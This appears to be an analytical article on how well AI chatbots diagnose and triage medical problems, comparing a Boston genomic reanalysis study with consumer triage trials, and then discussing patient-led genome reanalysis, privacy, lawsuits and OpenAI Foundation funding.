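The New York Post's story on the Boston study contrasted AI "in the right hands" with chatbots whose advice had sent people to the emergency room. Adam Rodman, one of the outside specialists NBC consulted, similarly saw the paper as an exciting demonstration of what AI can diagnose when doctors use it, according to NBC News Clone.

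Both comments suggest that the technology is the same and the difference is the doctors' involvement. But the Boston team also gave the model better information than a worried person at home could, and asked it a different kind of question.

| | Boston study | Health question to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Researchers, with a prompt they had refined on solved cases | A patient or relative, in their own words |
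| What information goes in | Coded symptoms and a filtered table of variants, usually from the child and both parents | Whatever the person thinks to mention |
| What the question is | Which gene best explains this illness, and what is the evidence? | What is wrong with me, and do I need a doctor? |
| Who checks the answer | At least two reviewers, then a certified laboratory | Usually only the person who asked |
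| What a wrong answer does | Mostly wastes reviewers' time or leaves a case unsolved | Can delay urgent care or cause needless worry |

The two uses also differ in how much time there is to check an answer. The Boston cases had been open for years, so a wrong candidate that took a week to rule out did little harm. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain may have to decide within the hour whether to seek care.

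Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (January 2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, more than 40 million people a day used ChatGPT for health information. Some of these uses carry little medical risk, such as understanding a bill or appealing an insurer's refusal to pay. But some users who had trouble seeing a doctor were diagnosing themselves or managing their own care.

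### What people leave out

The best evidence on how the public uses chatbots for symptoms comes from a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked participants to imagine being the patient in one of ten scenarios written by doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very bad headache at the cinema. Participants listed the conditions they suspected and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

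Three groups could each talk to a different language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) for as long as they liked. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
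| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The chatbot groups were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

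To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the facts needed to identify the condition. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

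The participants were acting, so real patients might do better or worse. A person who is really in pain knows more about it than a written scenario contains, but may also be frightened or confused. The models are also old; GPT-4o came out in 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions. The trial is still the closest thing to a direct test of consumers asking a chatbot for health advice, because in most other studies researchers type in the questions.

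### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health feature, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage, the judgment of how urgently a person needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results.

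They ran each of the 60 resulting vignettes in 16 variations, for 960 responses. The variations changed the patient's race and sex, added obstacles such as a lack of insurance, or had a friend or relative play down the symptoms. Three physicians had set the correct level of urgency for each vignette. Half the vignettes had a single correct answer.

| Correct advice | Responses | ChatGPT Health was right |
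|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

The errors in the first row were mostly harmless. When people could have stayed at home, ChatGPT Health usually recommended a scheduled appointment and never sent them to an emergency department. The errors in the last row made the news because the tool advised waiting a day or two in 33 of the 64 emergency responses.

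Those 64 responses came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The researchers also tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses. Including those responses would cut the failure rate from 52% to 17%, so the figure depends heavily on the choice of cases. The study found a serious weakness, but it can't show what share of real emergencies ChatGPT Health would miss.

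Reassurance from a friend or relative also had a fairly mild effect. In vignettes where two levels of urgency were both defensible, the share of responses that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3% with such reassurance, but 30 of the 32 shifted responses stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable.

Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who was not involved in the research, as saying that independent evaluation "should be routine, not optional." It also stresses that the findings are no reason for consumers to abandon AI health tools altogether. The release appears to overstate how many people use ChatGPT Health. It gives the number as 40 million a day, which Axios had published for ChatGPT as a whole two days before ChatGPT Health existed.

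### Was the test fair?

OpenAI objected to the method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios." The company told Medical Economics that it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. It added that only a limited number of people had access so far and that it was still improving the tool's safety before a wider release.

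Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), at Macquarie University in Sydney, tested a similar objection in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. The Mount Sinai prompt had told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no clarifying questions. The Macquarie researchers gave an asthma case of their own to five models, 25 times with the four letters and 25 times with a free answer. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

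| Model | With four letters | In its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The format of a question can clearly make a model look much worse than it is, but the four letters alone can't explain ChatGPT Health's result. The Sydney team could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region. They did run Mount Sinai's original asthma prompts, including the four letters, on GPT-5.2. It sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 variations of the symptoms-only version, while ChatGPT Health had done so in only one.

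ChatGPT Health's explanations also matched the letters it chose. It described the asthma attack as moderate and "not clearly life-threatening right now." In the Sydney experiment, by contrast, the models that picked the wrong letter recommended emergency care when they could answer freely.

Everyday wording and free answers didn't solve the problem in general, either. Across the Sydney team's 17 scenarios, the five models chose the right level of urgency in 70.1% of trials, up from 63.6% in the exam format. These figures are rougher than Mount Sinai's because the team used language models to write the scenarios and grade the free answers.

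OpenAI's point about follow-up questions is plausible, but the British participants could talk to their chatbots freely and still did no better than people using a search engine. OpenAI would need a similar trial of ChatGPT Health to show that conversation fixes the errors.

### The "half of answers are wrong" study

Nicholas Tiller of the Lundquist Institute in California and colleagues published another widely reported study in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. They asked each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated each of the 250 answers.

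According to HealthDay (2026), the experts found 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. The article *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* gives problematic-answer rates of 58% for Grok, the worst, 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer. They declined to answer only two of the 250 questions, and none reliably produced a fully accurate list of references.

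Tiller told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the worst advice would probably harm someone who followed it. The newspaper reported that one in five of the wrong answers was dangerous, but according to HealthDay's figures, one in five of all answers was highly problematic, or about two in five of the problematic ones.

These results are limited evidence of how chatbots answer ordinary health questions. The team chose topics full of misinformation and deliberately worded questions in ways that could draw out bad answers. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* lists this among the study's limitations, because it may have made bad answers look more common than they are. The team collected the answers in February 2025, before OpenAI released the o3 model that the Boston researchers used.

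### Newer models, and where chatbots help

The most recent sizable test is *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026, the researchers asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems, in wording a patient might use. A third of the questions described emergencies. The researchers asked every question twice, in separate conversations, to see whether the advice changed. Doctors who did not know which chatbot had written an answer graded it against a standard the team had set in advance.

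| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety errors | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Emergencies treated as less urgent than they were | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Consistent advice when asked again | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated four of the 50 emergency questions, or 8%. The difference between that and ChatGPT Health's 52% doesn't measure progress, because the questions were different and the chatbots could answer in their own words. Xiao and colleagues still advise against letting any of the three decide on its own whether someone needs emergency care. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since July, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of them.

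Other results are more favorable. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about a wrist injury from four chatbots. Eight answers, all from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, contained something inaccurate or misleading, but the researchers judged none of the advice potentially harmful. The 11 answers from ChatGPT 5.5 had no such errors. But every chatbot wrote above the sixth-grade reading level the researchers used as their standard.

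In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, the older ChatGPT 4o agreed with physicians about how urgently a child needed care in 76.1% of about 1,500 cases. Nurses agreed in 53.1% and Grok 3 agreed in 47.0%. The comparison treats the physician's decision as correct, so it measures agreement rather than what happened to the children. Still, it shows that a chatbot's triage is not always worse than a trained person's.

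Bean and colleagues also note that stories of patients who used a language model to diagnose themselves correctly are now common. We can't tell from these stories how often patients succeed, because someone whose chatbot was wrong has less reason to tell the story, or may not know it was wrong.

The safest everyday uses of a chatbot are those where a mistake would do little harm. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* lists translating medical jargon, brainstorming possible causes of symptoms, summarizing test results and preparing questions for a doctor's visit. The Boston model's task was closer to brainstorming possible causes than to triage, because it produced a list of possibilities and somebody else decided what to do about them.

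### OpenAI's two messages

On 18 June 2026, the day the Boston study appeared, OpenAI gave the public two rather different messages about it. In its own account, the company warned that the study does not endorse using o3 Deep Research, ChatGPT or any other OpenAI product for diagnosis, and is no reason for anyone, including clinicians, to rely on its models for diagnosis or medical decisions. But Ashley Alexander, its head of health, told NBC that people should not overlook what ChatGPT on their phones could already do.

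The statements don't strictly contradict each other. Alexander never told anyone to diagnose themselves, and cautioned against hype. NBC also reported that the research team thinks consumers should use language models only to help them navigate complicated medical information, not to diagnose or treat disease. But a reader who learns that AI diagnosed 18 children, and then hears about ChatGPT on their phone, could easily conclude that it can do the same. More people probably saw the NBC story than read the limitations section on OpenAI's site.

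OpenAI's written warning also covers clinicians, but elsewhere in NBC's report the authors stressed that the research showed how doctors across the country could use commercial AI systems to speed up their work. One retrospective study at one center is weak evidence for that claim, and OpenAI's warning is more accurate.

OpenAI had sent mixed signals about medical use before. In November 2025 it changed its usage policies on medical advice, and a spokesperson said that ChatGPT "has never been a substitute for professional legal or medical advice," according to Fortune (2026). Two months later it launched ChatGPT Health, which is meant partly to judge how urgently to encourage users to see a clinician. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that such products work as triage tools in practice, despite their disclaimers, because people consult them before deciding whether to get care.

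### The lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under state consumer protection laws. Harm to children gets most of the attention, but Iowa's suit also accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt others or themselves (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The eight suits are not independent findings, because the states coordinated them, used the same lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

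OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company also said that no system can be perfect, that it would keep adding safeguards, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. In the quoted statement, OpenAI did not respond to the allegation about medical advice.

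Florida had made the same allegation on 1 June, less than three weeks before the Boston study came out, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In November, Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that California had also sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims.

According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed in a private lawsuit, a man asked ChatGPT-4o whether he should go to the hospital for odd twinges in his body and tenderness in his groin. The chatbot allegedly attributed the tenderness to his history of gut and pelvic floor sensitivity and called it "not something dangerous." Hours later he had a medical emergency. This is one side's account, and a complaint quotes the parts of a conversation that help its case. But the alleged mistake resembles those in the Mount Sinai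 test, where ChatGPT Health identified a warning sign and then explained it away.

### Is it the doctors, the data or the question?

A model's accuracy seems to depend largely on the information it receives, even before a reviewer checks its answers. In the Boston team's practice runs on a mix of solved cases, o3 was right 94% of the time. In the British trial, models that received a doctor's full scenario named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. The Boston figure probably overstates o3's accuracy, but both results suggest that language models are good at naming a disease once a professional has assembled the facts.

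When members of the public supplied the facts, a relevant condition came up in only about 69% of conversations. That drop of roughly 26 percentage points reflects missing information and misunderstandings on both sides.

An even bigger drop came afterwards, as a relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of the conversations but in only about a third of participants' final answers. Participants were barely able to tell the chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones, since 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those the participants listed.

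The Boston specialists mattered most in checking the model's suggestions, of which there were probably dozens for every diagnosis. A far smaller share of the suggestions was right than in the British trial, because the cases were much harder. Families would have been badly misled if they had received them directly.

A doctor's involvement does not guarantee a better answer, though. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another study, AI assistance did not help radiologists read chest X-rays. A busy doctor who glances over a chatbot's answer may add little. The Boston reviewers, by contrast, worked from formal criteria, and a laboratory had to confirm each variant.

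The kind of question also matters. Given the same scenarios, the models in the British trial named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time but chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which accepted any condition from a list but only one of five courses of action. But the Mount Sinai results also suggest that urgency is hard to judge even with good data.

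Adding vital signs and test results raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. With this data, almost all patients who could safely stay at home got the right advice. The data did not help in emergencies, where the failure rate was 56.2% with it and 46.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

In one vignette, about a patient with suicidal thoughts, more data made the response clearly worse. A crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only the patient's thoughts and symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger. The Boston team never asked its model how urgently anyone needed care, the kind of question on which consumer chatbots have made their most dangerous mistakes.

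Narrowing a question doesn't automatically make it safer. The triage tests required models to choose one of four letters, and that narrow format made some models look much worse. The Boston question worked well because its answer named a specific gene and variant, which other people could check before anyone had to act on the answer.

The model may also explain some of the difference. o3 Deep Research spent several minutes on each case and searched the literature, while the British participants chatted with older, faster models. No study has tested the same model on the same cases with and without specialists, so how much each factor contributes is unknown. Cases in which people run their own genomes through AI come closer to separating the two factors, because these people can supply rich genetic data but have no team of reviewers.

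## Should patients run their own genomes through AI?

The Boston team used o3 Deep Research, which OpenAI calls a "publicly available research version of ChatGPT," so a patient with a copy of their genetic data could have tried something similar at home. Anyone trying it now would probably use a newer, stronger model.

In *When Genomic Reanalysis Leaves the Laboratory* (2026), the editorial that *NEJM AI* published with the study, Samuel Finlayson and Heidi Rehm considered what would follow if many patients ran their own genomes through AI. Rehm is one of the geneticists who wrote the ACMG/AMP criteria.

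### The editorial's argument

Finlayson and Rehm point out that experts recommend reanalysis, but patients often don't get it. Those patients have a legal right to their data, and the AI available to consumers keeps improving. Finlayson and Rehm therefore expect patient-led reanalysis to grow whether or not geneticists approve.

This is a prediction about what patients will do, and it could come true even if most of them get poor answers. The Boston study only partly supports the idea that patients would succeed, because specialists prepared the data and no patient operated the model. OpenAI also warns that access to a model does not replace sequencing, genetic counseling, confirmatory testing or specialist judgment.

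The editorial proposes protecting the privacy of patients who use AI on their genomes, letting them share their data voluntarily, and accrediting the interpretation of the results. According to NSGC's digest, the aim is to bring AI findings safely into routine genetic care.

A finding that stays in one patient's chat history can't help anyone else. Sharing it would help because a rare variant is hard to judge from one person. If two unrelated people have the same variant and the same unusual symptoms, that is evidence that the variant causes the symptoms.

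An accredited service could check a variant against professional criteria and issue a report that doctors could use. Doctors know that a certified laboratory's report meets a standard, and they can put it in the medical record. They have no such assurance about a chatbot's explanation, so they must either redo the work or ignore it.

Someone would still have to check the AI findings. Catherine Brownstein told Spichak that the world doesn't have enough geneticists to investigate every case thoroughly. If thousands of patients sent in findings, even an accredited service could develop a backlog.

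### How often does reanalysis happen?

Data from Boston Children's Hospital support the editorial's starting point. In *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care*, Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues (2026) counted 4,975 patients there with documented plans for reanalysis. Only 754 (15%) had received it. The researchers found the plans by searching clinical notes for certain words, so some may be only a doctor's suggestion that reanalysis might be worth trying one day. Even so, the gap is large for a hospital with so many genetics specialists.

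Delays are likely because the laboratory usually holds the genetic data while the doctor knows about the patient's new symptoms, and neither has to start a reanalysis. Rockowitz and colleagues cite a survey of 28 laboratories in which 86% relied entirely on clinicians to request reanalysis and only one did any automatically.

Some patients are also less likely than others to get a reanalysis. Among patients first tested since April 2019, doctors had requested a laboratory reanalysis for 9% of white, non-Hispanic patients and 5% of patients from other groups. Reanalysis often followed another appointment or a request from the patient, so people who knew to ask and could keep returning probably had an advantage.

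### What US law lets patients obtain

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law, also gives patients access to their records. A laboratory subject to the law must provide, on request, the finished report and "the full gene variant information generated by the test," according to *Does an individual have a right to access genomic information*, guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services.

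The patient needs that full list for reanalysis. Clayton, Appelbaum and colleagues note in *Does the law require reinterpretation and return of revised genomic results?* that the report sent to a doctor usually contains only a small fraction of the variants. That would not generally be enough for a new interpretation.

The law does not give patients a right to have their test results explained. HHS confirms that HIPAA does not require laboratories to interpret them. Clayton and colleagues, a group of legal scholars and physicians, reviewed the question in 2021 and found no US case, statute or regulation that created a duty to reinterpret a genetic test. Most laboratories ask patients to have the original doctor request a reinterpretation, and some may charge for it.

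Patients can also get only the data that the laboratory still has. Federal rules require laboratories to keep patient test records for at least two years, and Clayton and colleagues interpret this to include enough sequencing data for a reanalysis. They found little information about whether laboratories keep the data longer. The rule's text on FindLaw mentions "instrument printouts," and its wording fits an older kind of test better than a genome.

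At Boston Children's, the laboratory reanalyses that doctors requested came an average of 2.4 years after the first test, by which time a laboratory could lawfully have deleted the data. Kyra Benton's search for a diagnosis lasted nearly 20 years. Reanalysis becomes more useful as knowledge grows, but the data is also more likely to have been deleted, so patients should ask for a copy soon after the test. Clinics generally don't store the original files, though Boston Children's has received raw data from its main laboratory since 2019.

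HHS (2015) described a conflict between privacy rules, which require certain research laboratories to give participants their results, and laboratory rules, which don't allow laboratories to return uncertified results for use in treatment. People whose only sequencing was part of a research project might therefore obtain a file that no doctor can act on without a new test.

### From the raw file to a usable answer

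The most convenient file for a patient is usually a VCF, a table of the person's variants. Laboratories may also have BAM or FASTQ files, which hold the underlying DNA readings. These files are much larger, but software can search them for changes missing from the table. A file from a consumer ancestry test is a poor substitute because most such tests read only selected positions in the genome.

A person has about 5 million variants, according to *Precision Grounding*, a paper on connecting language models to genetic databases. Software can remove nearly all of them, but much work remains after that. Rockowitz and colleagues' filters reduced the data of 2,144 patients to 62,637 variants, about 29 per patient. A scoring program and two rounds of human review then cut the list to candidates for 42 patients.

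The filtered lists contained about 1,500 variants for every patient who had a candidate worth sending to a doctor. All had passed tests for rarity, effect on a protein and pattern of inheritance. A chatbot could write a plausible explanation for many of them, and nearly all those explanations would be wrong.

A patient could filter the file with open-source software such as Talos, the Australian reanalysis program, but installing and running it takes some technical skill. AI agents that write and run software can probably do much of this work now, though no study appears to have tested whether patients get reliable results that way.

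The parents' data would help too. At Boston Children's, 19% of patients tested with both parents had a variant of uncertain significance on their report, compared with 29% of those tested with one parent or neither. Without both parents' data, the hospital's software also had to apply stricter filters, which can discard the correct answer. An adult patient's parents may be dead, or may not want their DNA uploaded to a chatbot.

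The model also needs a good description of the patient's symptoms. NHGRI's *Leading AI models struggle to identify genetic conditions from patient-written descriptions* reports that older language models were significantly less accurate with patients' own summaries than with textbook-like descriptions. Copying the terms from a specialist's letter would probably help. But patients may also remember an odd feature that no doctor wrote down, which could be the clue the model needs.

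If a variant looks promising, a certified laboratory still has to confirm it. Confirmation may cost less than patients expect. When Boston Children's found a candidate through its own reanalysis program, it preferred to have the original laboratory reanalyze the case, which was free for the patient. If the patient had already used that free reanalysis, the hospital arranged a separate test. Patients elsewhere could also ask about free reanalysis, but a doctor would normally have to request it.

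This could leave some patients back where they started, with a doctor who won't ask. In the slide presentation *AI and Genomics*, the geneticist Nephi Walton describes a software engineer in his late 20s with a rare endocrine disorder. The engineer discussed his symptoms with an AI model and asked for genetic testing several times before his endocrinologist gave in. Walton does not give the result. He also describes a mother with no background in medicine or computing who used AI to ask a pediatrician for a test of one particular gene.

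Walton concludes that doctors need the same tools as their patients, or they will miss diagnoses and lose patients' confidence. NSGC (2026) is more cautious and says AI should "complement, not replace" the human side of genetic counseling. A counselor can check whether the AI discussed the exact variant in the patient's file or only the gene, which may cause several diseases.

### How people already use AI on their own cases

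In a 2026 poll by the health policy organization KFF, 19% of US adults said they used AI to interpret lab results or other tests, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*. Few of these tests were probably genomes.

The Wall Street Journal article that To Vima carried in August 2026 gives some examples from rare disease. Rachel Hinken of Long Island had long worried about her son Oliver. He was late to walk and talk, and at ten he was no more than 4 feet tall. Doctors told her he would catch up.

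In 2025 Hinken uploaded his photo to Face2Gene, an app for health professionals that looks for signs of genetic disorders in people's faces. It gave a strong match for a type of trichorhinophalangeal syndrome, which can cause painful bone and joint problems. Genetic testing and appointments with specialists confirmed the diagnosis and showed that Hinken had the syndrome too.

Her success is weak evidence about running a genome through AI, because she started with a photograph. The app suggested one condition, which a laboratory could then test for. But a patient who starts with a genome has many variants and no easy way to tell which one matters.

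Fidji Simo, who was OpenAI's second-ranking executive until July 2026 and is still a part-time adviser, has used ChatGPT to analyze her own whole-genome results. She has POTS, a nervous system disorder, and has also used the chatbot to research experimental treatments and come up with tests to discuss with her doctor.

Simo already had her diagnosis by then, and the Journal reports no discovery from the genome analysis. She believes today's AI would have shortened her nine-month search, but she was talking about symptoms that doctors had blamed on a difficult pregnancy, not about her DNA. She also has ties to OpenAI and founded a company that studies conditions like hers. Most patients don't have her resources or her interest in AI doing well.

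The clinical geneticist Xiao Peng, who helped confirm the Hinken family's diagnoses, told the Journal that AI tools still make mistakes. Peng finds them better at producing leads, translating jargon and compiling research than at making diagnoses. Peng thinks they can search faster and more widely than a person, but that a person still has to put the evidence together.

The article also cites a study of 90 complex rare disease cases, apparently Cathy Shyr's at Vanderbilt. Two chatbots found the right diagnosis in 13% and 10% of cases, while doctors' earlier review of the records had found it in 5.6%. The Journal presents this as a success for AI. For a patient at home, it matters more that the better chatbot was wrong or had no answer in 87% of cases, though newer models may do better.

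Danielle Carnival runs the Undiagnosed Diseases Network Foundation, a nonprofit for people doctors have been unable to diagnose. She told the Journal that AI could help patients organize their records and find the right specialists. But she worried that more information without a clear next step would confuse them. "We put too much responsibility on the families to quickly become experts," she said.

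### False alarms and false reassurance

A patient working alone would see all the wrong candidates, without reviewers to reject them as there were in Boston. If their case resembled those in the study, they would typically get two to six variants, and the chance that any of them led to a diagnosis would be only about one in 20.

A wrong candidate diagnosis could lead to unnecessary scans, alarm relatives or affect a decision about having children. The couple in Horn and colleagues' illustrative case asked for an urgent termination after reading about a syndrome their first child had. A chatbot's mistaken diagnosis could put a family in the same position over a syndrome their child doesn't have.

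AI can get even a question about a single, known variant wrong. *ChatTogoVar* (Mitsuhashi, Fujiwara and Yamaguchi, 2026) compared GPT-4o, a version of GPT-4o that looked variants up in a Japanese database, and an older chatbot for questions about variants. Two specialists graded the answers to 150 questions, and the version with the database scored highest on 135.

The researchers had built the winning system themselves, and GPT-4o is an old model. A current chatbot that searches the web may perform more like the version with the database. Still, patients should check that the chatbot has looked up their exact variant rather than answered from memory. Older services that interpret raw genetic files have had similar trouble. Clayton and colleagues cite reports of many errors from one of them, Promethease, and noted in 2021 that no federal rules covered such services.

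An empty result from an AI can also mislead a patient. The Boston study did not systematically look for several kinds of genetic change, and a patient's genetic data file may not show them. Someone who takes an empty result as proof that their disease isn't genetic might turn down a better test.

### Who else learns about the genome?

The genetic counselor Daniel Riconda (2026) warns that HIPAA may stop protecting genetic data when a patient pastes it into a public chatbot. The law applies to health care organizations and the companies that work for them, not to every company that receives health information. Another federal law, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, restricts the use of genetic information in health insurance and employment, but it does not stop life insurers from using it.

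Uploading a patient's genome also exposes relatives, who share much of the patient's DNA. A parent who uploads a child's genome reveals a good deal about both parents and makes the choice for a child who may be too young to object. Deleting the name from the file does not guarantee anonymity, because the DNA itself can identify a family.

Riconda advises patients to find out whether the company stores their data, trains its models on it or lets them delete it. Riconda also suggests looking for a way to ask a question without including a name, the full report or the raw data. A patient can ask about one variant from a report, for instance, and reveal very little. But unlike the Boston team's approach, this safer method can't find a variant that the first laboratory left off the report.

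The editorial's proposal for voluntary sharing has the same problem. Patients with very rare variants gain the most from being matched with others but are also the easiest to identify. A sharing system would need to let them withdraw and have a rule for relatives who never agreed to sharing.

### The cost of never being reanalyzed

Doing nothing also carries a risk. At Boston Children's, 440 patients had a laboratory reanalysis at a doctor's request, and 64 (about 15%) had a variant added or upgraded. Not every upgrade is a diagnosis, and doctors probably chose patients who had new symptoms or other reasons to look again. The hospital's own program found candidates for only 2% of the patients it covered, though doctors strongly suspected that 33 of the 42 candidates were causing the patient's disease.

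One reanalysis therefore has a small chance, probably under 10%, of diagnosing a typical undiagnosed patient. That chance is still worth having when the data already exists and a second look may be free. The few patients whose diagnosis would lead to a specific treatment could lose years of it by waiting, and others would miss useful screening or family planning advice.

A patient whose last analysis was several years ago should ask their doctor to request a laboratory reanalysis before trying a chatbot. A reanalysis is more likely to produce a result doctors can use, and it doesn't require giving the genome to another company. Nearly all the Talos diagnoses came from the first pass, so one thorough reanalysis may be more useful than many casual attempts at home.

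AI makes more sense when the doctor refuses, the laboratory has nothing new to offer or the patient wants to understand an uncertain result. The patient can then take one or two candidates to a geneticist, with the exact variants and the papers the model cited, and ask whether a certified laboratory should test them. A doctor can check a short list much faster than a long chatbot transcript. The patient shouldn't change a treatment or make a decision about a pregnancy because of a variant until a laboratory has confirmed it and a specialist has agreed that it explains the illness.

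It is unclear whether this would reduce the inequality in who gets reanalysis. A chatbot doesn't require a referral, so it could help people whose doctors never offer reanalysis. But a patient still needs the file, some technical help and a doctor willing to order the test. People of non-European ancestry are among those most likely to miss out on reanalysis. They would also face a higher risk of false alarms if they tried it themselves, because laboratories have less data on them.

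## What is planned for more patients and other hospitals?

A doctor elsewhere who wants the Boston team to run its AI workflow on a patient still has to go through the Manton Center. Catherine Brownstein said on OpenAI's panel that this "shouldn't be the case." The center has a grant to build a tool that other clinics can use. By early December 2026, neither the center nor OpenAI appeared to have announced a finished tool or a partner hospital.

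| Plan | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Genetics "copilot" for other clinics | Has a grant; the center is building it |
| Secure upload of cases by outside clinicians | Goal |
| Frequent, cheap reruns of old cases | Goal |
| Alerts when a new paper bears on an old case | Goal |
| Study at several hospitals, with a comparison group | Recommended |
| Research on *S1PR1* and vitiligo | Under way |
| ThinkRare, a Canadian tool that finds untested children | In use at one hospital; wider use needs money and approval |

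### The grant

The money comes from the OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund, which began in September 2025 with $50 million for nonprofits and similar organizations. The Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community groups that December, after an open call. Digital Watch's *People-First AI Fund awards support to 208 US nonprofits* reported that the other $9.5 million was to be "Board-directed." PYMNTS's *OpenAI Foundation to Disburse $40.5 Million in Grants to Nonprofits* reported that this second wave would go to organizations whose AI projects were already advanced and could grow.

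The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) lists six recipients in the second wave of grants, including the Manton Center. The Foundation announced them before mid-June, so the center had secured the funding by about the time the study appeared.

The Foundation does not appear to have published the Manton Center's share. An equal split would give each recipient just under $1.6 million, but the Manton Center is a single research center, while another recipient, OCHIN, supports more than 2,200 care sites in 42 states.

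The length and conditions of the grant are also unclear. The first-wave grants were unrestricted, but the Foundation does not say whether the second-wave grants are too. This matters because software is only part of the cost of a diagnosis, and an unrestricted grant could also pay for laboratory tests and for people to review candidates.

The Fund's next round seems unlikely to provide more money. It gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in October 2026, with community services, the arts and local journalism as its priorities (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The Foundation's health program is much larger, with more than $125 million in grants (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026), but it pays for scientific datasets. A tool that reruns thousands of cases will cost money to run for as long as anyone uses it, and nobody has explained who will pay for that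 after the grant ends.

### How the Foundation differs from the company

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, unlike OpenAI, the company behind Brownstein's earlier NextGenAI grant.

A restructuring left the OpenAI Foundation in control of OpenAI's business, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Those holdings were valued at the end of 2025. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences and several other areas.

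The two boards also have nearly the same members. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the company, all but two of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

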